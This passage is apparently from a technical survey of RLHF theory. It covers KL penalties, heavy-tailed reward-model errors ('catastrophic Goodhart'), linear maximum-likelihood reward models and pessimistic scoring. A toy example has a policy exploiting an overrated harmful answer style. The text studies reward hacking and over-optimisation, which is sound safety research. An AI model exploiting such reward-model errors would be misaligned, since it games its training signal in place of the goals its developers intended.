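A lead of 50,000 on a one-in-a-million answer means an average error in R̂ of about 0.05, five times the limit of 0.01. Spreading the overrating across more styles does not reduce the total. So in this example D becomes safe at ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5 without any assumption about the learner. This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, because C depends on the penalty and is now around 50,000. With this penalty, however, training also does much less to raise the probability of good answers that were initially rare.

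The general guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove goes further and gives the regret to expect from a given number of comparisons. It does require assumptions about the learner, which must fit the comparisons by maximum likelihood and search a class of policies that contains the right one. The rewards those policies imply must also stay within a fixed range.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly criticises the KL penalty for limiting how far the policy can move without correcting the errors in R̂. The paper also points out that some recent large-scale training runs have no KL penalty. One of its examples, though, uses rule-based rewards, so there is no learned R̂ to exploit.

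### Does ordinary RLHF avoid the worst cases?

Fluri and colleagues say that they analysed the biases of "vanilla RLHF" and that these do not appear to prevent the worst mismatches. Theorem 6.1 cannot fully support this claim.

The theorem fixes two objectives, the loss for R̂ and the penalised reward for the policy. These rank candidate functions but don't specify the procedure that chooses one. When πref gives every answer some probability, the only functions that minimise the comparison loss are R itself and versions of R shifted by a constant for each prompt, and all of these lead to the right policy. The harmful reward models have a slightly higher loss, but many harmless ones have the same loss, so the objective ranks them equally. Which one training returns depends on the architecture, the pre-trained weights, the sample of comparisons and the path that gradient descent takes, none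 of which appear in the theorem.

At λ = 0.1, a network that scores every harmful style near 0 leads to a policy that gives a harmful answer about once in 20 million attempts, while a network that scores the cat-emoji version at 3 leads to a policy that writes it almost every time. Theorem 6.1 shows that the objectives of RLHF do not exclude the second network, but it gives no reason to think that network is more likely than the first.

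Lambert lists several sources of error in RLHF, including reward models that cannot fit people's preferences, reward models that overfit, and imperfect training of the policy. Theorem 6.1 represents the first two with a single limit on R̂'s loss and assumes the policy is trained perfectly.

"Vanilla" also excludes later rounds of labelling. Huang and colleagues note that collecting feedback during training can reduce over-optimisation, although it is often too expensive. If the cat-emoji answer makes up half the output after one round, three-quarters of the comparisons in the next round will include it, and labellers will quickly bring its score down. Another overrated style could then take its place, so the number of rounds needed again depends on the learner, specifically on how well it generalises each correction to the other 999 styles.

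The policy step, by contrast, is no longer a black box, because anyone can calculate the optimal policy from R̂, πref and λ. In a toy example where R is known, they can also calculate that policy's regret. Real training only approximates the optimal policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, the usual algorithm for this step, as an approximate optimiser that works from sampled answers. Among 100,000 answers to the bomb prompt sampled from πref, the cat-emoji answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

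Approximation can also make things worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that, when rewards are 0 or 1 and the network cannot represent the ideal policy, a network trained with a weak KL penalty will collapse onto a few high-scoring answers instead of keeping the variety that the formula implies. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that practical systems clip the KL term, which introduces another error. Its bounds account for this error separately from those due to limited sampling and the learned reward.

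The choice of R̂ remains a black box, but the formula makes the worry about it more precise. At λ = 0.1, a developer needs to know how likely it is that at least one of 1,000 harmful styles gets a lead of about 1.4 over the refusal. That probability depends on how the errors in R̂ are distributed, and if the distribution has heavy enough tails, the KL penalty can fail altogether.

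## Random errors: light and heavy tails

Instead of allowing every R̂ with low average error, an analysis can assume that the errors follow some statistical pattern. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error:

R̂(a) = R(a) + X(a)

They make assumptions about X, particularly how often it takes extreme values when the answers come from πref, but none about the algorithm that produced R̂. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

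### What makes a tail heavy

Let F̄(x) be the probability that an error exceeds x. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without limit for every t above 0, so F̄ falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones.

Extreme errors are much rarer when the tails are light. A normal error exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near the middle, but an error drawn from it exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 4,800 draws.

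Strictly speaking, no R̂ that scores answers of limited length has a heavy tail, because there are finitely many answers and so the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### High scores at almost no KL cost

Theorem 1 says that, starting from any heavy-tailed distribution, one can find another whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, scaling down everything below. A share c/t of the draws now exceeds t, so the mean is at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

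(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t))

With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so raising t drives the penalty to zero without lowering the mean, however large c is.

Suppose errors follow a power law with F̄(x) = 1/x³. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the mean and requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the original distribution. Raising that probability to one in a thousand would require about 1 nat if the tail were exponential, with F̄(x) = e^(−x), and about 500 nats if the errors followed a standard normal distribution.

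Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limit on the KL divergence also limits how much the mean can rise, and this maximum rise approaches zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most σ√(2d), so 0.01 nats can raise it by at most 0.14σ.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model adds one token at a time, with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole answers by their scores and find next-token probabilities that produce exactly the new distribution of answers.

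Together, these results mean that if R has a light tail and R̂ a heavy one, some policies have an enormous average score, almost no KL divergence from πref, and a true reward no better than πref's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. None of the three theorems requires the errors to be independent of the true reward. The group's earlier forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that such a policy would be hard to recognise from its behaviour, because it acts like πref except when, very rarely, it picks an answer with an extreme score.

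"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, a different failure from the one Fluri and colleagues describe. In the bomb example, a policy with almost no KL divergence from πref still refuses about 99.9% of the time. A policy that writes the cat-emoji answer half the time has a divergence of 6.2 nats.

The theorems also show only that these policies exist, not that training would find them. With a heavy-tailed R̂, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. They worry more about set-ups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because once the average score is high, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

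The researchers tested this on a small language model, Pythia 1B, by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to its reward. The error grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5 nats. At first the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. By the end, its answers used it a very large number of times and the scores had passed a billion. Because the researchers built the error themselves, the experiment shows that the pattern can occur in RLHF but not how often it would.

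### When errors are light-tailed and independent

Theorem 4 gives a more encouraging result. If X and R are independent and both have light tails, and R has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R̂/λ), which equals exp(R/λ) · exp(X/λ). If X is independent of R, the error factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels, and the policy's true rewards have the same distribution as if R̂ had no errors. When R and X are both normal, training raises the average true reward by σ_R²/λ and the average score by (σ_R² + σ_X²)/λ. If the two spreads are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the score.

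The theorem as printed omits the independence condition, although Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that it is needed. The claim is false without it, because if X were always −2R, R̂ would equal −R and the best-scoring answers would be the worst ones. The cancellation also requires tails lighter than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the average of exp(X/λ) becomes infinite once λ is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

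Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation, in which the system picks at random among answers that score above a threshold t. Both assume that X and R are independent.

- **Heavy-tailed errors (Theorem 5).** If R has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to its original level as t rises. When a sum of two independent quantities is huge and only one of them has a heavy tail, that one is almost always responsible.
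- **Light-tailed errors (Theorem 6).** If F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) goes to zero, so that each further unit of error becomes ever rarer, the average true reward grows without limit as long as R has no upper limit. Getting a very high score from error alone is then too improbable, and the accepted answers must have high true rewards as well.

Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulating best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, for N up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily with N. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it rose at first and then fell. In five of six cases, the decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably raised the true reward.

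El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, both small by the standards of 2024. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores were approximately normal, and so were Starling's scores for the generated texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution but no clear sign of a power law.

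Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so an adversarial search also looked for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.2377, but Llama's log-probability for it was −1,339.70. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's.

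The paper reports a gain in average score of 0.02571, calculated as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), but that expression equals about 0.019. Adding the two numbers instead of subtracting gives the printed result, so Llama's average score was probably −0.3329, with the minus sign omitted. The printed formula for the KL divergence has a similar sign error. Neither error affects the conclusion that the search found nothing like the enormous scores at small KL divergence described in Theorem 1.

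Newer reward models mostly look light-tailed on ordinary answers too. *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, for both correct and incorrect answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a Skywork reward model's scores for attempts at competition mathematics. The distributions were lopsided and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well in all nine additional cases tested. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 answers to each test prompt with a reward model that stood in for the true reward. In all four examples shown, the longer tail was on the low side, and an optimiser does not select low-scoring answers.

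*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports heavy tails for some of 500 prompts, but it uses the term differently. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to 1.

These measurements support the light-tail assumption less than they seem to. They cover the scores rather than the errors alone, and heavy-tailed errors could in principle cancel out heavy-tailed true rewards, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. The samples are also tiny compared with the number of possible answers, so they could easily miss a rare answer with an extreme score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted the standard statistical model for values beyond a high threshold nor checked whether such a fit would remain stable at different thresholds.

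Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test deliberate attacks, they trained a policy to find raw token patterns, meaningful or not, that a Skywork reward model overrates. The scores developed a noticeably heavier upper tail with a KL penalty than with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more severely. These scores came from the attacking policy's answers, whereas Theorem 1 concerns answers from πref. The experiment shows that an attack can find extreme scores, but it doesn't show that πref produces them often enough for the theorem to apply.

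### The bomb example with random errors

The bomb example shows how much an assumption about errors can add. The numbers below are invented for illustration. R̂ scores the refusal at exactly 1, which is reasonable because refusals make up 99.9% of the data. It scores each harmful style at 0 plus an independent normal error with mean 0.

This assumption goes beyond those of Kwa and colleagues, whose distribution describes how errors vary across the answers that one reward model scores. Here the distribution also describes how the scores might vary between training runs, so we can ask how likely a harmful R̂ is.

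If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a given style outscores the refusal when its error exceeds 3.33 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.00043. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 styles outscores the refusal is 1 − (1 − 0.00043)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 35%. Without a penalty, this is also the probability that the optimal policy is harmful.

The KL penalty changes this substantially. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each harmful style by exp(X/0.1), which averages exp(0.3² / (2 × 0.1²)), or about 90. It multiplies the probability of the refusal by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The expected harmful share is therefore about 0.001 × 90 / 22,000, or 4 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for πref.

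| Standard deviation of the errors | One given style beats the refusal | At least one of 1,000 does | Expected harmful share at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000003 | 0.03% | 0.3 in a million |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 35% | 4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | almost 100% | about 0.5% |

In the black-box analysis, D is unsafe in all three rows at ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5. Assuming normal errors lets us distinguish cases that are the same in the black-box analysis, but it also makes the answer very sensitive to the standard deviation, which is hard to measure. Raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the expected harmful share more than 1,000 times larger, while the expected average error on D rises only from 0.00024 to 0.0004.

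The shape of the tail matters even more than the spread. For the cat-emoji answer to make up half the output at λ = 0.1, its score has to reach about 2.38. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that any of the 1,000 styles scores that high is about one in a trillion. If the errors instead follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the chance is about 34%. The heavy-tailed errors also give a slightly lower expected average error on D, at 0.00019, so choosing the reward model with the lower expected average error would mean choosing the more dangerous one.

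A developer who suspects heavy tails can set λ to 1, which reduces the 34% to about 0.2%. Adding the χ² penalty of Huang and colleagues, which raised the lead required to about 50,000, reduces it to roughly one in 20 trillion. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a Rényi penalty keeps the average score bounded for many heavy-tailed distributions, though their theorem does not cover power laws such as this one. Kwa and colleagues suggest in a forum post giving the reward an upper limit or capping how far training can raise the odds of any action. An upper limit has a drawback when the true reward itself has a heavy tail. In their example, a stock-trading system would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

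### Errors that depend on the true reward

Kwa and colleagues say that the independence of X and R "seems to be violated in practice", partly because earlier experiments had found over-optimisation in RLHF. Light-tailed, independent errors should prevent over-optimisation. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

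The bomb example also violates the assumption, because R̂ scores the refusal exactly and makes errors only on harmful answers. Its behavior is therefore quite different from what Theorem 4 predicts. As λ goes to zero, the policy settles on whichever answer scores highest, and when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, that answer is harmful 35% of the time.

Real reward models show some evidence of this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compared scores for correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This wider spread can put more incorrect than correct answers among the highest scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and an equal number of incorrect answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation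 of 1.5. Among answers scoring above 5, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 14 to 1, even though both tails are light.

The independence assumption is hard to weaken. It is not enough to assume instead that the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward R is standard normal and the error has a variance of 4 when R is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers of middling quality. They state that the average true reward of the accepted answers tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because answers with R near 1 need the least error to pass. The counterexample still works, since the average true reward does not grow without limit.

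Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, replace independence with specific kinds of dependence. If R and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true reward of answers scoring above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They show that the true reward keeps growing if a is larger than b. Otherwise, a negative covariance can make it fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true reward falls by 0.25 points for every point added to the threshold. In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the true reward is small, and optimisation drives the true reward to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

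### Errors that different answers share

The probabilities for the bomb example also depend on the assumption that errors on different harmful styles are independent. This is unlikely to hold for a reward model built from a language model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models tended to overvalue common tokens and undervalue references to certain identity groups, which suggests that errors are shared across whole classes of answers.

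Suppose all 1,000 harmful styles share a single normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that any of them outscores the refusal falls from 35% to 0.04%, because there is one chance of a large enough error instead of 1,000. If the styles fall into 50 languages and share an error only within each language, the probability is about 2%.

Under a KL penalty, by contrast, sharing errors makes the worst outcomes more likely. When all the styles rise together, a lead of 0.69 is enough for them to make up half the output at λ = 0.1. The chance of this is about 9 in a billion, compared with one in a trillion for independent errors. The expected harmful share stays at about 4 in a million, but more of it comes from rare training runs that go badly wrong.

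A shared error may also have a nonzero average. If labellers like confident, detailed answers, R̂ might overrate every harmful style by 0.5 on top of the independent errors. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and λ = 0.1, this multiplies the expected harmful share by e⁵, or about 148, raising it to 0.06%. Without a penalty, at least one harmful style would almost certainly outscore the refusal.

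## A known estimator: linear rewards fitted by maximum likelihood

The normal errors in the last example were a guess, and a slightly different guess changed the expected harm more than a thousandfold. If the learner is simple enough, an analyst can derive its errors instead. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this for a reward model that is a weighted sum:

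R̂(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The numbers φ₁ to φ_d are features of the answer, and θ₁ to θ_d are their weights. Training changes only the weights. For a language model, the features are usually the output of the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, often a few thousand numbers per answer.

The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the comparison loss of RLHF. Zhu and colleagues assume that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward R is a weighted sum of the same features with unknown weights θ*. They also limit the overall size of the weights to B.

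### A bound on the fitted weights

Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and let θ̂ be the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of ((θ̂ − θ*) · xᵢ)² over the comparisons) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant whose value the paper doesn't specify. The left side is the typical error in R̂'s estimate of the reward gap between two answers that labellers compared. It is a data-weighted norm, in which an error in a weight counts only to the extent that the compared answers differ in the corresponding feature.

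When one answer is much better than the other, nearly every labeller chooses it, so the comparison provides little information. The factor γ accounts for this. If the scores of two answers can differ by at most 1, γ is about 0.2. If they can differ by as much as 5, γ is about 0.007, and the same guarantee takes almost 900 times as many comparisons.

So far this is only low average error on the data, which is where Fluri and colleagues start. What the weighted sum adds is a link between answers, because the same few weights score all of them. For any two answers whose features differ by x, the error in their reward gap is at most the left side above multiplied by

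κ(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

where Σ is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the comparisons. This factor measures coverage. It is small if many of the compared pairs differ in the same way as the two answers in question, and it has no limit if none do.

This makes it possible to bound the probability that the black-box analysis leaves out. Suppose R̂ would have to misjudge the gap between the refusal and a harmful answer by m for the harmful answer to come out on top. Setting the bound equal to m and solving for δ gives

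probability of such an error ≤ exp(d − n γ² m² / (C² κ²))

Once n is large enough to make the exponent negative, the probability falls exponentially with more data, provided κ stays the same. The bound holds for all pairs of answers at once, so there is no need to add up the chances of 1,000 separate errors or guess how they are correlated.

In practice the bound is often too loose to use. With 4,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.63. Since γ is never more than 0.25, the bound on the typical error is at least 2.5 times C, while the gap that matters in the bomb example is only 1. The formula is more useful for showing what the risk depends on than for calculating it.

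### How common harmful answers inform the score of a rare one

Suppose the reference policy refuses 99.9% of the time and writes each harmful style once in a million answers, and the network gives all 1,000 harmful answers the same features, including one for harmfulness that the refusal lacks. Then only the difference in reward between a harmful answer and the refusal matters, and its true value is −1. This model can't represent the R̂ that overrates only the cat-emoji answer, because it gives every harmful answer the same reward.

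Among 10,000 comparisons, about 20 pair a refusal with a harmful answer. There is a 98% chance that none of these pairs includes the cat-emoji style, but they still determine that style's score. Maximum likelihood matches the predicted choices to the observed ones, so R̂ ranks the harmful answers above the refusal only if labellers chose the harmful answer in more than half of these pairs. Each labeller chooses the harmful answer with probability 27%. With exactly 20 such pairs, the chance that labellers choose it in more than half is about 0.7%. With ten times as much data and 200 such pairs, the chance is about one in a trillion.

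The KL penalty reduces the risk further. At λ = 0.1, the harmful answers need a lead of 0.69 to make up half the output, which would take at least 14 wrong choices out of 20. The chance of that is about 7 in 100,000.

In the black-box analysis, this D is unsafe at ε = 0.01 however many comparisons the developer collects.

### More data of the wrong kind

Maximum likelihood can fail even when the linear model is correct. Theorem 3.9 shows this with four answers and three features. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the third feature is zero for every answer.

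| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted score after one unlucky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Labellers compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the other. Comparing a₁ with a₂ gives evidence only about the second weight, because they differ only in the second feature. All the evidence about the first weight therefore comes from the single comparison of a₂ with a₃.

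In that comparison, the labeller prefers a₂, the worse answer, with probability 27%. When this happens, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the limit B allows, since a higher weight always makes the observed choice more probable. The last column gives the resulting scores for large n, with B = 2 as in the proof. A greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring answer, picks a₁, whose true reward is one point lower than that of a₄.

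Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n above 1. They multiply the probability of the unlucky choice by 0.5 to allow for bad luck in the other comparisons. Such bad luck is very unlikely when n is large, and a direct calculation then gives an expected loss of about 0.27.

The failure persists with any amount of data because the design never repeats the comparison needed to estimate the first weight. If that comparison made up a fixed share of the data, however small, the weight would eventually converge to its true value. The theorem therefore shows the risk of data sets that grow without becoming more varied. As with the cat-emoji answer, further rounds of labelling on the current policy's answers would help. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies this repeated setting for general classes of reward functions, and notes that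 greedy policies take less computation than ones that seek out uncertain answers.

### A style with a feature of its own

The cat-emoji answer can serve as a₁. Suppose it has the harmfulness mark and a feature that no other answer has. The true weight of this extra feature is 0, since the emojis do not change the harm.

With 10,000 comparisons, the style most likely never appears, in which case the loss does not depend on the extra weight. Zhu and colleagues let the learner return any of the weights that fit equally well, so the black-box assumption applies again to this one weight. A training procedure that started the weight at zero and left it there would be harmless, but maximum likelihood does not require the procedure to do that.

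There is a 2% chance that the style appears, almost always just once, in a comparison with a refusal. If the labeller then picks the cat-emoji answer, maximum likelihood raises the extra weight as far as B allows. Unless B is tight, R̂ then ranks bomb instructions above the refusal. The chance of this sequence is about 0.5%.

That is small for one style, but suppose each of the 1,000 styles has its own features. If the 20 informative comparisons involve 20 different styles, a single wrong choice is enough to put a harmful answer on top, again assuming that B is loose. The chance of at least one wrong choice is 99.8%. When the styles shared a feature, the same labellers and the same amount of data gave a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer on top.

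*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) offers one remedy. After each update of the reward model, the method moves the labels towards the model's predictions, so a single surprising choice no longer counts as certain. The scores of answers that rarely appear in the data then stay close to their initial values.

### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to score each answer by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible. Let f stand for the right side of the bound on the fitted weights. All weights whose distance from θ̂ is at most f, in the data-weighted norm, form a confidence set, and with probability at least 1 − δ it contains θ*. For a single prompt, the lowest score in the set is

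pessimistic score of a = θ̂ · (φ(a) − v) − f · κ(φ(a) − v)

The vector v is a reference point, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. It determines which answers count as familiar but does not change the ranking under θ̂.

In the four-answer example with v = 0, the penalty on a₄ shrinks towards zero as n grows, because nearly every comparison gives information about its one feature. The penalty on a₁ doesn't shrink, because only one of the n comparisons gives information about the first weight. Its κ therefore grows like √n, which cancels the 1/√n in f. As a result, the pessimistic policy avoids a₁ and a₂, and with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

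The general guarantee, Theorem 3.2, bounds the loss by a constant times f · κ(φ(π*) − v), where φ(π*) is the average feature vector of the best policy's answers, so only the best policy needs good coverage. Proposition 3.2 of Fluri and colleagues depended on the rarest answer in D because any overrated answer could ruin the result. Pessimism removes that dependence by heavily penalizing answers that the data barely cover. Theorem 3.10 shows that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

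The bomb example is especially easy because the refusal is by far the most common answer, so a developer would set v to its features. The refusal then has no penalty, and its pessimistic score is exactly 0. As long as the confidence set contains θ*, every harmful answer scores at most its true lead, which is −1. So the policy refuses with probability at least 1 − δ, even if every style has its own feature and the developer has very little data.

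This case is easy because the best answer is also one that πref writes often. If πref wrote the only good answer once in a million attempts, pessimism would penalize that answer too. The guarantee would then be weak relative to the best policy, though it would still hold relative to any other policy that the data cover well. The χ² penalty of Huang and colleagues has a similar drawback.

### Pessimism in real language models

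Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that computing these scores for a neural network is usually impractical. They see the ordinary KL penalty as a rough substitute, but that penalty depends on how rare an answer is, regardless of its features. A set of bomb instructions in an unusual language counts as unfamiliar under this penalty even if the network represents it exactly like the English version. Another substitute is to train several reward models and use a low estimate from the group.

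Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, come closer to the original formula. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a short vector z that keeps only what helps predict preferences. During policy training they subtract a multiple of

√((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

from the reward, where μ and S are the mean and covariance of z over the reference model's answers. This is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is. If both answers in every comparison were independent draws from the reference model, Σ would be about 2S, and the penalty would match the one above apart from a constant. The paper's preference data come from existing public collections, however, so its penalty measures what is familiar to the reference model and not what the comparisons cover.

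The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Answers that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward model lay far from the reference distribution. Miao and colleagues compared their distance penalty with a KL penalty on Llama 2 7B, using the same reward model and GPT-4 as the judge. The distance penalty won 57% of comparisons and lost 13% on prompts about helpfulness, and won 30% and lost 24% on prompts about harmlessness. The outlier pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model's internal representation, so the method depends heavily on finding suitable features.

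### Algorithmic stability, with the true reward supplied

Zhu and colleagues assume that the policy step finds the exact best policy for its scores. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, instead study the policy that gradient ascent produces, using algorithmic stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing any one training example changes the result very little. Such an algorithm cannot fit individual examples closely, so the policy's performance on the training prompts is a good guide to its performance on new ones.

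Their policy has the exponential form described earlier, with rewards that are linear in fixed features, and it trains on n prompts with a KL penalty. Their main assumption is feature coverage. Apart from a remainder that shrinks like 1/n, the features of every possible answer must lie in directions that already vary in the training data. Ignoring logarithms, they prove with high probability that the gap to the best policy is of order

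- n^(−1/2) for a policy at which the training objective is flat;
- n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4) after T steps of gradient ascent on all the prompts;
- n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/8) after T steps that each use one random prompt.

To match the first rate with 10,000 prompts, full gradient ascent would need about 100 million steps and the random version about 10¹⁶. These are upper bounds, and actual training may converge much faster.

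The rates do not depend explicitly on the number of features, but their constants depend on how evenly the features vary. If the cat-emoji style has its own feature, that feature varies about 1,000 times less than the harmfulness mark. The ratio in the constant is then about 3 billion, so for training prompts like this one the bound is uninformative until n exceeds that. Coverage of rare answers also matters.

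Li and colleagues also assume that the true reward of every answer to the training prompts is available, which matters more for the question about harmful reward models. Their setup has no R̂ and no labeller, so the result covers only the policy step. It fits training with checkable rewards better than RLHF with a learned reward. Under their strongest coverage assumption, and with enough prompts, the true weights are the only point in the allowed region where training can settle. A learner that sees only noisy comparisons has no such guarantee.

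### A bound that includes the learned reward

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* restores R̂ and drops linearity. Both R and R̂ run from 0 to 1, and the paper makes three assumptions:

1. The policy never gives an answer that D gives no probability, and the χ² divergence between the policy's answers and D is finite.
2. R̂ has a bounded average squared error on D.
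3. The average size of log(π(a|s) / πref(a|s)) over the policy's answers is finite.

The result concerns the difference between the penalised score a developer measures and the one the policy would get with the true reward and the exact penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a policy fixed in advance, this difference is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error:** (1 + 2λτ) · (√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)), for n test prompts with K answers each;
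- **Reward error:** √(1 + χ²) · √(average squared error of R̂ on D);
- **Clipping error:** λ times the average amount by which clipping shortens the log ratio.

The number τ is the clipping threshold, beyond which the KL penalty stops growing. A PAC-Bayes argument extends the result to policies that a developer chooses after seeing the test data.

In the cat-emoji example, suppose R̂ scores that answer at 1, the maximum, instead of 0, and is right about everything else. Its root-mean-square error on D is 0.001. For a policy that always writes the cat-emoji answer, √(1 + χ²) is 1,000. The reward term is the product of the two, which is 1. This equals the true error in the policy's average reward, so tightening the term would require assuming more about R̂.

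The paper therefore still treats the reward learner as a black box. The bound takes the error of R̂ on D as given and multiplies it by the largest factor that the policy's shift allows. It does not estimate how likely the learner's errors are to occur where the policy will go.

Nobody can measure the error of R̂ on D directly, but a developer can estimate the χ² factor by computing the probabilities of answers under the policy and the reference model. This factor can become very large for long answers. Suppose training changes each token's distribution so that 1 + χ² equals 1.1 at every step. Over 100 tokens, the product is about 14,000, and its square root is about 117. Guaranteeing that the average reward is right to within 0.1 would then require a root-mean-square error below 0.0009 on D.

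Clipping the log ratio steadies the training signal, but it also carries a practical risk because it removes part of the penalty where a policy has moved furthest from πref. At λ = 0.1, the cat-emoji answer needed a lead of 1.38 to make up half the output. If the developer clips the log ratio at 5, the penalty for always writing that answer falls from 1.38 to 0.5, and a lead of about 0.47 is enough under the clipped objective.

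### What the linear model costs

Assuming a linear learner lets a safety analysis derive an actual probability of failure, and researchers still find the model useful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses it to decide which comparisons to collect when language models replace some of the human labellers. However, each of the model's assumptions can fail in a way that matters for safety.

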